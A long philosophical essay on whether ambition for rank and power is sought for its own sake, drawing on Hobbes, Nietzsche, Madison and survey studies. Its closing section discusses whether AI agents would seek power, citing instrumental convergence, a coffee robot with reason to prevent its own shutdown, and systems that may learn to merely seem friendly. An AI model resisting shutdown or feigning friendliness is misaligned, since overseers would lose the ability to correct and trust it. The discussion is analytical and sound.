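Nurses sit with patients at night, and parents learn to cook, without anybody ranking them, so none of this shows that people would stop working without rivals. Hobbes himself described a motive that needs no rival. He thought that all philosophy began in curiosity, an appetite for knowing the causes of things, and that astronomy came from wonder at the movements of the sky. He added that a man chasing riches or authority gets little pleasure from asking whether the motion of the sun or of the earth makes the day, since the answer will not help him get what he wants. Similarly, a scholar who cared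 only about rank would work hard on whatever question his rivals were working on, but would have no reason to take up one that nobody else had noticed.

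## Whether superiority and power are sought for the sake of happiness

A scholar who chooses his questions by watching what his rivals work on clearly cares about being ahead of them, but he may care only because he thinks being ahead will make him happier. We can call someone a reducer if he thinks that every desire to rank above others, or to control them, is a desire for a means to one's own enjoyment or satisfaction over time. A reducer can accept that ambition is strong, often lasts a lifetime and can ruin friendships. He need not be an egoist either, because his claim is only about desires for rank and power.

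### The trade-off test

Two motives are distinct if a person would knowingly give up some of what one aims at to get more of what the other aims at. If a man wants a car only to get to work quickly, he will leave it at home once he learns that the train is quicker. If he keeps driving anyway, he must want something else from the car too. Similarly, someone who wants rank only for the sake of happiness will turn it down if she believes it will make her less happy.

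Suppose a law firm offers Nadia, one of its partners, the post of senior partner. Her pay, hours and clients would stay the same, and the partners would still decide everything by vote, so she would gain no power over anyone. But her name would go to the top of the letterhead. Her colleagues are also her friends, and she expects them to resent her promotion. She thinks her happiness in each of the ten years before she retires would average 7 out of 10 if she declined and 6 if she accepted. After thinking about the offer for months and talking to the last senior partner, who was lonely in the post, she accepts.

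Nadia has given up ten points of happiness, spread over ten years, for a higher rank, so she does not want rank only for the sake of her own happiness. But she may not want it for its own sake either, because she might want to please her mother or encourage younger women in the firm. To show that rank is an ultimate motive, we would have to rule out such purposes one at a time, as Batson did with the benefits people get from helping.

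Nadia might have declined if she had expected to lose three points a year instead of one. She could still have wanted rank for its own sake, since people can want two things for their own sake and want one of them more. A single refusal is therefore only weak evidence for the reducer's view, though a single informed acceptance is strong evidence against it.

We can apply the same test to power by imagining that Nadia would gain control over the staff but no title. The experiments in which people paid for the right to decide did not test this, because the participants gave up money rather than happiness.

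### How a reducer could explain Nadia's choice

A reducer cannot explain Nadia's choice by saying that her forecast was mistaken. People often misjudge what will make them happy, and Butler thought that nearly everyone looks for happiness in honours, although ambition mostly brings worry. So the reducer can explain a politician who expected to enjoy office and hated it. But Nadia expected to be less happy. If she turns out to enjoy the post, that will not explain why she took it, because people act on what they believe at the time. The reducer has to say that she secretly believed she would be happier. That may be true of some people who complain that it is lonely at the top, but he then has to reject what people tell him about their expectations whenever it conflicts with his theory. He would also have trouble explaining a former senior partner who was lonely in the post for five years and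 stands for it again.

The mistake might lie in her choice instead. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has argued that when people choose, they give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things they can measure, such as pay. Rank is also easy to measure, so perhaps Nadia follows a rule of taking the higher post, adopted because higher posts usually make people happier. This is a good explanation for someone who accepts without thinking, but not for Nadia, who has noticed that following the rule will make her somewhat less happy this time.

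A reducer could also say that she may have thought about lonely lunches and forgotten the small thrill of seeing the letterhead. If that thrill is worth more than a point a year, she has not given up any happiness. We can check this by asking her to forecast again with the thrill in mind. If she still expects to be less happy overall, the reducer has to find the pleasure somewhere else, perhaps in the moment when she accepts. But then he is saying that she gave up ten points of happiness for a few minutes' delight. He has replaced the claim that people seek happiness over time with the claim that they do whatever feels best now.

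Finally, a reducer could define happiness so that it includes rank. Let *h* be Nadia's enjoyment, and let *w* be the number of points that the title adds to her happiness apart from any enjoyment it brings. Then:

- If she declines, her happiness is *h* = 7.
- If she accepts, her happiness is *h* + *w* = 6 + *w*.

If Nadia accepts, the reducer can infer that *w* is more than 1, and if she declines, that it is less than 1. Either way, he can conclude that she chose the happier life, so nothing she does could count against his view, and he cannot predict what she will do. Hobbes's definition of felicity as continual success in getting what one desires has the same effect, because Nadia desires the title and gets it.

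Anyone who replies this way makes the reduction true by definition and gives up the original claim that *w* is zero, so that rank matters to people only through the enjoyment it brings. Someone who allows *w* to be greater than zero disagrees with his opponent only about what to call Nadia's desire.

He could make the claim testable by fixing *w* beforehand. Suppose he holds that such a title adds 1.5 points to anyone's welfare, and that people always choose what is best for them. He would then predict that everyone in Nadia's position will accept a loss of one point and refuse a loss of two. That prediction could easily be false. Even if it were true, people would want rank as part of their good, not as a means to enjoyment.

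### Nietzsche on power and pleasure

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people want power and feel pleasure when they get it, rather than wanting power for the sake of pleasure. Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, explains this view as a reply to Arthur Schopenhauer, and begins with a puzzle about disappointment. The French novelist Stendhal longed for years to go to Paris and study mathematics, but when he got there he was bored and wondered whether anyone could be happy.

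Schopenhauer thought that every desire is a painful lack and that satisfying it only takes the pain away. Once our desires are satisfied, we have nothing left to want and become bored, so life swings "like a pendulum to and fro between pain and boredom". Reginster takes this to mean that we also want to have something to desire. Nobody can satisfy this desire and all their others at the same time.

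However, a prisoner can be bored although he badly wants to get out, because there is nothing he can do about it. People can also be bored when they have plenty to do, if it is too easy. Reginster concludes that a bored person lacks a challenge, and he thinks that the desire for one is what Nietzsche meant by the will to power. On this reading, people want to overcome resistance, and three things have to be true for them to succeed:

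1. They want some particular thing, such as to solve a problem or win a game.
2. Something makes it hard to get.
3. They overcome the difficulty.

Reginster rejects the common reading of Nietzsche as saying that people want to dominate one another, because a person can dominate others who offer no resistance. A tyrant whose subjects obey him at once has complete control but nothing to overcome. Nietzsche wrote in *On the Genealogy of Morality* of "a thirst for enemies and resistances and triumphs", but someone who wanted only control would prefer not to have enemies.

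One of Nietzsche's favourite examples was the contests of ancient Greece. A wrestler wants to win, but he also wants an opponent who might beat him. Once he wins, he has no one left to overcome, so he needs a new opponent, and probably a better one. Reginster thinks this is why success so often disappoints people, even when they have achieved something worthwhile.

This differs from Hobbes's view that people pursue power after power because they need more of it to protect what they have. Nietzsche thought the wish to preserve oneself was a symptom of distress. Zhao (2017) therefore argues in *To Live or Not to Live* that Nietzsche would count Hobbes's desire for power as a weak form of the will to power, because it aims only at survival and physical well-being.

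### Whether pleasure is the aim or a sign of success

Nietzsche called pleasure and displeasure "mere consequences, mere accompanying phenomena" of the striving for power. A climber feels discomfort and fear on difficult rock, and pleasure as she gets past it. She could take a cable car if she wanted only to be at the top, or stay at home if she wanted to avoid discomfort. Her pleasure is a sign that she is succeeding, but on Nietzsche's view it is not why she climbs.

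Katsafanas (2015), in *Fugitive Pleasure and the Meaningful Life*, adds that the struggle and the moments of fear are part of what attracts people to climbing. He takes Nietzsche to hold that people do not simply seek pleasure and avoid pain, but will endure a great deal of pain, and even seek it, if they think it has a point, as some religious ascetics do.

Someone who thinks people seek power for the sake of happiness can accept all of this about climbing. Perhaps the climber has learned that reaching a summit is much more enjoyable after a hard climb than after a cable car ride, and puts up with the fear for the sake of greater pleasure later. Her choice of a difficult route therefore fits both views. To decide between them, we would need to know whether she would still choose the climb if she expected an easy walk to give her more pleasure overall, both during and afterwards. We cannot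 learn this from Nietzsche's examples. Several of the passages in which he denies that people seek pleasure also come from notebooks he did not publish, so they may not be his considered view.

Part of the disagreement is about what "happiness" means. Katsafanas distinguishes the happiness of having no obstacles, which is comfort, from the happiness of overcoming them. In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche defined happiness as the feeling that power is growing and resistance is being overcome. In that sense, people who pursue power successfully are happy, and Nietzsche disagrees with those who reduce the desire for power to a desire for happiness only about whether people pursue power in order to get that feeling.

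Katsafanas attributes to Nietzsche the more ambitious claim that people aim to overcome resistance in everything they do. The argument is that all human activity comes from drives, and that every activity that comes from a drive aims at overcoming resistance as well as at some particular end. Katsafanas calls the claim counterintuitive and defends it in other work.

Many actions do not seem to fit the theory. A man who lies in a warm bath, scratches an itch or takes the lift does not appear to be looking for difficulties. A defender could say that the bather had to get up and turn on the taps. But if that counts as overcoming resistance, so does any action, and the theory becomes as empty as the claim that people always seek happiness when happiness is defined to include whatever they want.

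Nietzsche himself described people who avoid exertion, the last men of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, who want warmth, light work and small pleasures. Katsafanas argues that they have lost the values that make a struggle seem worthwhile, and that this loss frustrates their deepest aim. He points out that nobody repeatedly slams a hand in a car door for the challenge, so people need to think that something is worth struggling for. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that everyone always wants resistance harder to believe. If whole communities could settle for comfort, as Nietzsche feared, their desire for resistance would seem weak or absent.

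It is easier to defend the more modest claim that some people sometimes want a challenge for its own sake, and would accept a less happy life to have one. If true, this would refute the view that people seek power, in Nietzsche's sense of overcoming resistance, only for the sake of happiness. But it would not show that anyone wants superiority. A mathematician can struggle with a problem without comparing herself with anyone. And if a tennis player's strongest rival withdraws from a tournament, she has reason to be pleased if she wants to be first, but will be disappointed if she wants resistance to overcome.

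### Relative income, spite and status

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between a world in which they earned $50,000 and others earned $25,000, and one in which they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose to earn $50,000, although they could have bought twice as much in the other world.

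Many people say they would give up a lot of money to be ahead. But Solnick and Hemenway did not ask respondents which world would make them happier. Someone who expects to spend her life envying richer neighbours may think she would be more content with $50,000. The result is therefore compatible both with the view that people seek superiority for its own sake and with the view that they seek it for the sake of happiness.

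In an experiment they reported in 2001, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let people win real money by betting, gave some of them an extra sum, and then allowed each person to pay to destroy part of what others had. Most people did so, although it left them poorer. They tended to destroy more of the money held by the richest participants.

Suppose that one participant has £8 and another has £10. If the first pays £1 to destroy £4 of the other's money, he is left with £7 and the other with £6, so he is poorer but now ahead. He may have done it to be ahead, or because he thought the other person had not deserved the extra money. Zizzo and Oswald found that many people cared about whether such money was deserved. He may also have expected to feel better afterwards. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people care only about their own money, but not against the view that they seek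 superiority for the sake of happiness.

Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed several hundred studies of status in 2015 and concluded that the desire for it is a fundamental human motive. They defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. They found that people in very different cultures seek it, watch for changes in it and react strongly when they might lose it. They also argued that people do not want status merely because they want to belong.

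The desire for status can be fundamental in this sense without being ultimate. One reason given for calling it fundamental is that people's well-being and health seem to depend on their status, which is what we would expect if people wanted status because it makes them happy. Someone who holds that view can still agree that everyone wants status, and that they do not want it just in order to belong.

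The finding that respect from peers raises well-being does not settle whether people seek respect for the sake of happiness either. In 2012 Anderson and three other colleagues reported four studies that compared the respect people have in groups such as their friends or co-workers with their income, education and occupation. Respect predicted happiness better. When the researchers followed people over time, well-being rose and fell with respect. A reducer can say that people seek respect because it makes them happy, while Hume would say that it makes them happy because they already wanted it. The studies also measured respect rather than rank, so they do not show that people are happier when they are above others.

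Anderson, Hildreth and Daron Sharps found in 2020 that people with high status want status more than people with low status do, even when the experimenters had assigned the status at random. This also leaves open whether people seek status for the sake of happiness. They might learn how pleasant high status is and want more of the pleasure, or they might come to want status for itself, as Mill thought misers come to want money.

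### Choices that depart from predicted happiness

The trade-off test requires asking people both what they would choose and what they think would make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, did this with 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. The patients and students each considered several imaginary decisions, while those in the national sample considered one each, and most people answered both questions. In 83 per cent of cases, on average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier.

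The other 17 per cent of answers are more interesting here. The table gives the share of Cornell students who chose one option although they expected to be happier with the other, excluding those who expected no difference.

| Decision | Gave up happiness for the first option | Gave up happiness for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 2% | 3% |
| Higher income than colleagues, or higher income in dollars | 2% | 14% |
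| Fame after death, or a higher income | 8% | 17% |
| A more selective university, or a more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| A boring internship that helps one's career, or an interesting one that does not | 35% | 3% |

The choice of fruit shows how often people gave inconsistent answers when only their own enjoyment seemed to be at stake. Inconsistent answers were much more common for the selective university and the boring internship, and almost everyone who departed from their prediction did so in the same direction, a pattern that carelessness would not produce.

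The students who gave up happiness for a selective university resemble Nadia, but Benjamin and colleagues described the university as high in quality as well as extremely selective, so a student might have chosen it for the teaching rather than the rank. The researchers also asked how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life, including social status, and estimated how well each aspect predicted the choice with expected happiness held constant. For the universities, sense of purpose and family happiness had coefficients of 0.17 and 0.14, while social status had only 0.06. Status mattered more for the internships, at 0.16, but family happiness and sense of purpose mattered at least as much. Over all ten decisions, a one-point difference in expected status shifted the choice by about an eighth as much as a one-point difference in expected happiness.

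The question about income isolates rank much better. It offered two jobs that differed only in pay. In the first, people would earn $100,000 while others at their level earned $85,000. In the second, they would earn $105,000 while others earned $120,000. If many people wanted to be ahead for its own sake, we might expect some to choose the first job while admitting they would be happier in the second. Only 2 per cent did. Another 43 per cent chose the first job and expected it to make them happier. So about 96 per cent of those who chose the first job could have chosen it for the sake of happiness.

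This suggests that many of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents also expected to be happier in the world where they were ahead. The 14 per cent who gave up expected happiness for the extra $5,000 are evidence against the view that people seek only happiness, but they accepted a lower rank to get the money. Those who chose fame after death are a better example of a distinct motive, because they could not hope to enjoy the fame itself. But only 8 per cent chose this, and some of them may have wanted to influence the history of art, which was also part of the offer.

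The study also bears on the reducer's replies. The researchers asked about expected happiness, so mistaken predictions of happiness cannot explain the results. When they asked students whether any choices that went against their predictions had been mistakes, only 7 per cent said yes, although 23 per cent thought they might regret them. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists who call such choices mistakes have misunderstood what people want. We can test the idea that people seek a momentary pleasure by looking at the students who predicted how happy they would feel in the first few minutes after choosing. Their choices departed from their predictions 22 per cent of the time, the same rate as for students who predicted their happiness in life as a whole.

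A more serious worry is that the decisions were imaginary. A student may say she would choose the selective university because that sounds like the sensible answer. Asking people both what they would choose and what would make them happier may also have encouraged them to give different answers. When the researchers asked each person only one of these questions, the average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

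People may also differ in how much happiness they would give up. In a survey published in 2017, Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos gave nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States pairs of lives to choose between, one with more happiness and the other with more of something else, such as income, health or career success. Most people chose the happier life, though many preferred to be healthy. In *Better the devil you know* (2021), Adler, Dolan and colleagues asked 4,000 people to choose between happiness and physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. If rank works the same way, people at the top of an organisation will be more willing than others to give up happiness for rank, and we will learn little about them from a survey of the general public.

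### Medical residencies and prestige

Doctors in the United States make a real choice of this kind when they leave medical school. They apply for three to seven years of hospital training through a national system that matches students to programmes. Each student ranks the programmes by preference. The matching procedure gives almost all of them a reason to rank honestly, and they usually think about the decision for months.

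Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools shortly after they had submitted their rankings of residency programmes and before they knew where they would go. The students listed their four favourite programmes in order, then predicted how happy and how satisfied with life they would be at each, and where each would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated the programmes on nine features, including prestige and status, location, stress and career prospects.

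The researchers then compared how much each feature counted in the students' choices and in their predictions. Prestige counted for more in the choices, whichever of the three measures of well-being they used, while social life counted for more in the predictions. These results suggest that a student who expects to be equally happy at a prestigious hospital and at a friendlier one will tend to put the prestigious hospital first.

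A reducer might reply that students accept a few unhappy years in exchange for a happier career. But the students had rated career prospects separately from prestige, so the weight they gave to prestige was not just a concern for the career prospects they had in mind. The researchers also asked the students to predict their happiness over four periods that together covered the rest of their lives. Using all four predictions brought some of the estimates closer to the students' choices, but overall it did no better than a single question about life satisfaction.

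This study is better evidence for a distinct motive than the surveys of imaginary decisions, because the students had to live with what they chose. It probably understates the difference between choices and predictions, since people who have just listed their choices may make their predictions fit them. But the students' choices and predictions agreed in many cases, so the study does not show that prestige usually outweighs happiness.

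It also does not show that students want to be superior to one another. Everyone who trains at a famous hospital shares its prestige, and a student may value it because patients will trust her or because her parents will be proud. Whether a place would suit their husband, wife or partner also carried more weight in the students' choices than in their predictions of their own happiness. If they were willing to give up some of their own happiness to suit a partner, they were not pursuing only their own happiness, whatever their reasons for wanting prestige. To find out whether any of them wanted rank for its own sake, the researchers could have asked them to choose between two hospitals with equally good reputations, one where the student would be the best in her year and one where she would be average but happier.

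## What the answer implies for human ambition

Employers, voters and colleagues have to deal with ambitious people, usually without knowing what those people want. An offer that would satisfy one ambitious person may leave another as restless as before, or make her more dangerous.

Suppose Ruth is the deputy leader of a city council. She has tried twice to replace the leader, Martin, and is about to try again. The leader decides who chairs the committees and how much each of the city's twenty wards can spend. Everyone agrees that Ruth is ambitious, but they disagree about why.

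### Three explanations of one candidate

Perhaps Ruth is afraid. Martin has sacked two committee chairs who voted against him, and she expects him to sack her next and then close the library in her ward. If so, she wants power for the sake of security, and the council could satisfy her by giving chairs a fixed term and each ward a guaranteed budget. She needs a rule that Martin can't change on his own, because he could break a promise as soon as she withdrew.

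Or perhaps she likes running things. A guaranteed budget for her ward won't let her decide what happens in the other nineteen, so she will carry on seeking power. The council could put her in charge of housing, which might satisfy her for a while, since people who want power for its own sake don't necessarily want an unlimited amount. But nobody knows how much would be enough, and each new post would make it easier for her to get the next. It would be safer to limit what any leader can do, and to make sure others have the authority and the will to stop her.

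Or perhaps she and Martin joined the council in the same year, and she can't bear to be below him. Doubling every ward's budget would not help, because Martin would still be above her. But the council could change what its members compete for by rotating the leadership, or by creating separate posts for housing, transport and schools. Several people could then each be first in something, at least until the councillors began to rank the posts.

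The table shows how Ruth would probably respond to three offers.

| Offer | If she wants security | If she wants power for itself | If she wants to outrank Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term and a guaranteed ward budget | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| Control of housing, with no title or publicity | Carries on, unless the post protects her | May stop for a time | Carries on |
| The post of lord mayor, who ranks above the leader but decides nothing | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |

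A wrong guess about Ruth's motive could make things worse. If she is frightened and the council restrains her by taking away some of her powers, she will have more to fear and more reason to fight. If she loves power and the council gives her a job for life to reassure her, she can plan her next move in safety. A rule that stops the leader from sacking chairs would help in both cases, because it limits Ruth if she wins and protects her if she loses.

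A reducer would say that Ruth wants security, power or rank only because she expects it to make her happier. If he is right, the council could also try giving her information. Former leaders could tell her about the midnight phone calls and the friends they lost, and she might decide the job was not worth having. Information would not deter someone like Nadia, who knew the senior partnership would make her less happy and took it anyway.

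### Hobbes's incentives for power-seekers

Hobbes's sovereign protects people, so they no longer need to seek power out of fear. But protection doesn't satisfy those who enjoy conquest, and they may think it cowardly to obey anybody.

Several scholars have thought that Hobbes meant to educate power-seekers. *War by Other Means* (2018) argues that he did not expect this to work on all of them. Leo Strauss suggested that Hobbes would teach them that glory is imaginary and frighten them with the prospect of death. But people who enjoy winning have little reason to care whether glory is imaginary, and those who risk their lives for the pleasure of conquest are not easily frightened.

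Hobbes compared the most stubborn people to stones so hard and irregular that they get in the builder's way. In the Latin edition of *Leviathan*, he doubted that a sovereign could make people honour a man for refusing a duel, because readiness to fight is a sign of courage and "nature is stronger than laws".

Even if the state can't change these people, it can give them reasons to keep the peace. The sovereign can offer them offices and titles, though he can also take them away or spoil them. In one of Hobbes's examples, a king of Persia let a man wear the royal robe, but only as the king's fool. Someone who does not want to depend on royal favour can get rich instead. Hobbes counted riches as honourable because they are a form of power, and he thought the just price of anything was whatever the buyer and seller agreed on. A shrewd merchant could therefore profit from a slow-witted one without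 treating him unjustly.

*War by Other Means* adds that Hobbes's tax policy would encourage such people, because he held that rich and poor owe the state the same amount for defending their lives. This incentive is weaker than it sounds, because Hobbes went on to recommend taxing people on what they consume. A rich man who lived lavishly would therefore pay more than a poor one.

A power-seeker could also keep his contempt for other people, provided that he hid it. Hobbes defined war as any period in which people's will to fight is sufficiently known, and peace as all other time. He asked people to acknowledge one another as equals even if nature had made them unequal. According to *War by Other Means*, the drawback of this peace is that clever people may exploit the rest while appearing civil. Hobbes never openly advised them to do so, and he condemned the idea that powerful men may break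 through the laws as if they were cobwebs.

Hobbes's incentives are best suited to people who want to stand above others, because the incentives change what these people compete for. A nobleman who might have raised an army can try to become the richest man in the county instead. But the choice of prize matters. Hobbes noticed that men who want military command have a reason to prolong wars, since they can win military honour only in war.

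None of these incentives restrains the sovereign himself. Hobbes argued that a monarch has good reason to look after his subjects, because he can't be rich, glorious or secure if they are poor, contemptible or weak. That reason may restrain a king who wants riches or safety, but a king who enjoys controlling people could keep them prosperous and still interfere in everything they did.

### Madison's rival offices

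The defenders of the American constitution worried more about the people who held power. In *The Federalist 51*, a New York newspaper essay from February 1788, Madison asked how to stop one branch of government from gradually taking over the others' powers. He thought the people who ran each branch needed the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and a man's own interest must be tied to the rights of his office.

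Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He also didn't want the branches to control one another's pay, because a judge who relies on the legislature for his salary is independent only in name. Since the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, he wanted to divide it into two houses elected in different ways.

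The executive was weaker than the legislature and might need strengthening. An absolute veto seemed the natural defence, but Madison feared that a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

Suppose Ruth becomes leader and tries to take over the planning committee's decisions. If Omar, who chairs the committee, loves power as much as she does, he has a reason to resist, because he loses every decision she gains. He would also resist if he wanted to protect his ward or enjoyed the standing the chair gives him. Madison's arrangement can therefore work without anyone knowing what Omar ultimately wants.

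But Madison's remedy works only if Omar gets what he wants from his own office. If Ruth can make him deputy leader, his ambition gives him a reason to help her, so it matters who controls appointments. He may also give way if they belong to the same party and he cares more about its success than about the powers of his committee. And if he wants only a quiet life, he may not think the planning committee is worth a fight, so the remedy also requires some ambition in the people who are supposed to check Ruth.

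Hobbes would have objected that rival powers with nobody above them are likely to end up at war. But Madison called the government's dependence on the people the primary control on it, and rivalry between offices an additional precaution. He also thought that a large country would have so many different interests that a majority could seldom unite to oppress everybody else. Ruth and Omar have less need to fight their quarrel to the end if the voters can remove them both.

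### Whether ambition is good for the ambitious

These institutions protect other people from Ruth, but they don't help her judge whether she is wise to want the job. Butler thought that the worries and disappointments of ambition mostly outweigh its satisfactions. In *On the Value of Aiming High*, Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller (2012) tested whether ambitious people do better over a lifetime. They used records of 717 people from a study of very bright children. The psychologist Lewis Terman began the study in California in the 1920s, and researchers continued it for seven decades.

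The more ambitious people stayed in education longer, held more prestigious jobs and earned more. But Crees (2012) reported that they were only slightly happier than the others. He also quoted Judge as saying that ambition had a negative effect on how long people lived. Judge's paper does not support this, because it found no significant overall effect of ambition on mortality.

The small difference in happiness gives Butler some support, since people who work for decades to get ahead might hope for more. But it doesn't show why they pursued success. They may have expected success to make them much happier and been wrong, or they may have wanted it whether or not it made them happy. The ambitious were also no less happy on average than the rest, whereas Butler's claim would suggest that ambition left them worse off.

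Terman chose the children for their high intelligence, so they were unusually likely to get what they aimed at. Ambition might do much less for people with less ability. Many of the women in the study also grew up when most prestigious careers were closed to them. The researchers could not make people ambitious at random, so something else, such as good health or a confident family, could have contributed to both the ambition and the success.

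Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller measured a general striving for success, which could include the desire for security, power or rank, or the desire to do good work. An average may hide large differences between people with these different motives. Perhaps those who wanted to do good work became much happier, while those who wanted to beat their colleagues became less happy.

The study also can't show whether ambition is good for other people. Suppose two equally able lawyers apply to be a judge, and the more ambitious one gets the post because she prepared harder. Her ambition has helped her, but the other lawyer has lost the post, and the public still has one judge. If both had prepared twice as hard, both would have given up more evenings at home, and still only one would have got the post. The public gains only if the extra preparation makes the winner a better judge.

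### Volf against striving for superiority

In *The Cost of Ambition*, the theologian Miroslav Volf (2025) argues that we should strive for excellence and stop striving to be better than other people. One of his examples is the emperor Justinian, who according to legend entered the newly finished church of Hagia Sophia and said, "O Solomon, I have outdone you."

Justinian also had a living rival, Juliana, a rich woman from an imperial family who had already built a magnificent church. Volf tells the story in *How Striving to Be Better Than Others Makes Us Worse*, a Yale Center for Faith & Culture podcast episode about the book. When Justinian wanted her money, she melted down her gold and put it on the ceiling of her church, where everyone could see it but he could not get it.

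Volf thinks that striving to be better than others makes us undervalue what we have. Suppose your neighbour parks a Porsche next to your small car, which runs perfectly well. Your car is as useful as it was yesterday, but you now think less of it. Milton's Satan is a more extreme case. On Volf's reading, he cannot bear to rank below God, and he sees the beautiful world God made only as something to rule.

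Volf also thinks that striving for superiority makes our self-respect depend on who is around us. He has watched students who were at the top of their school classes arrive at Yale, find themselves among thousands like them, and lose their sense of their own worth, though they are no less able than before. Bob on Books' *The Cost of Ambition* (2025), a review of Volf's book, also mentions that we usually rank people by a single feature, such as wealth, and so overlook most of what is distinctive about them and ourselves.

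His remedy is to value ourselves simply for being human, as parents value a newborn who has not yet achieved anything. He bases this on God's unconditional love and quotes St Paul's question, "What do you have that you did not receive?" An atheist could accept much of the argument. A pianist did not choose her ear for music or her first teacher, whoever or whatever gave them to her, so she can't take full credit for playing better than somebody who had neither.

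Defenders of rivalry usually reply that it produces excellence. Volf concedes that people sometimes perform much better when they compete, and his own example of Hagia Sophia supports his opponents, since it is a great building that people still enjoy. Justinian might have been content with a plainer church if Solomon had never built a temple, but he might also have built one as fine if he had cared only about its beauty. We can't determine which from a legend about what he said when he saw Hagia Sophia.

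### Competitive and noncompetitive value

*Competitive Value, Noncompetitive Value, and Life's Meaning* (Landau, 2024) offers a way to tell how much a person cares about competitive and noncompetitive value. Something has competitive value for us to the extent that we value it because it lets us win against others. Landau imagines Muriel, a philosopher who knows more philosophy than anyone else on her street, until a miracle gives everyone as much knowledge as she has. If she then values philosophy less, the difference is the competitive value it had for her. Whatever value remains is noncompetitive.

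On Landau's account, people can compete without valuing victory, like the two couples who bid for the same house. They can also compare themselves with others without wanting to beat them. A runner may time herself against a faster friend to find out what is possible, and take no pleasure in it when the friend gets injured. So Volf's critics can't defend striving for superiority by pointing out that we need comparisons to know what excellence is.

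Landau accepts that for many people the wish to win is a stronger motive than the value of the activity itself. But that wish can also make people give up. Another of his characters, Arthur, is the best pianist in his social circle until a better one joins it, and then he may not want to play at all. Suppose a contest leads two pianists to practise five more hours a week each, and leads three others, who each practised four hours a week, to stop. The contest has added ten hours of practice a week and removed twelve. That may be worthwhile if we want one superb performance, but not if we want people to have music in their lives.

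Winning is also a less reliable source of meaning in life. It depends on luck and on how well other people do, and it is often all or nothing. Two scholars may write almost equally good books, but if there is only one prize, one of them gets all the competitive value. Landau thinks a life can be meaningful without any victories, and that victories in hot-dog-eating contests alone would not be enough to make a life meaningful.

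Landau does not dismiss competitive value altogether. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that nothing about a thing's worth follows from how it compares with other things. Landau replies that walking on the moon would have added less meaning to Neil Armstrong's life if he had been one of fifty astronauts who did it at the same moment. That seems right, but there may be another explanation. One of fifty astronauts makes little difference to whether anyone reaches the moon, so we may admire Armstrong for what he helped bring about, not for beating anybody.

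Landau concludes that the best balance varies from person to person, and that we should be more cautious about pursuing competitive value than noncompetitive value. This is more persuasive than condemning all rivalry, because some people enjoy competing and work better for it without wishing their rivals harm. Ruth could find out whether she is one of them by imagining that a newcomer takes over housing and builds twice as many homes as she did. She might be a little jealous and still be glad the families have somewhere to live. If she would rather the homes had never been built, voters have a reason to choose someone else.

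## Whether artificial agents would seek power or superiority

Madison could assume that people who hold office are often ambitious. It is harder to know what to assume about an artificial agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its beliefs about the world to achieve its goals. Some writers argue that such agents need not want power, because people's desire to dominate comes from evolution. Others argue that the agents would seek power because it would help them achieve almost any goal.

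### The desire to dominate

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which he adapted from a 2018 book, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who expect intelligent machines to conquer us confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Humans are both intelligent and eager to dominate their rivals only because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them both traits. A designed machine could be more like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes an earlier complaint by Pinker that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

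The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Male Asian elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate, while females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference.

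These examples show that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone, but machines might still acquire that desire from something other than evolution. Training is also a form of selection, because developers strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. If the score depended on beating other systems, training might favour a general desire to beat them.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares the selection of AI systems to the domestication of animals. Designers, customers and regulators decide which systems survive, and they mostly want friendly ones. This is a good reason to expect less aggression than natural selection produced. But developers may find it hard to tell a friendly system from one that has learned to seem friendly, whereas a dog breeder can see which puppies bite. Customers may also reward qualities other than friendliness.

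### Power as a means to almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His argument does not rely on any desire to dominate. One of his examples, in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), is a chess-playing robot. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it will try to get more of both even if it cares only about chess.

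In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim now known as instrumental convergence. The claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to try to stay in existence and acquire resources, among other things, because doing so would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

LeCun and Zador's article led to an online argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. There, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot that wants only to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In the copy on the website Parlons Futur, he stressed that the robot has "no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

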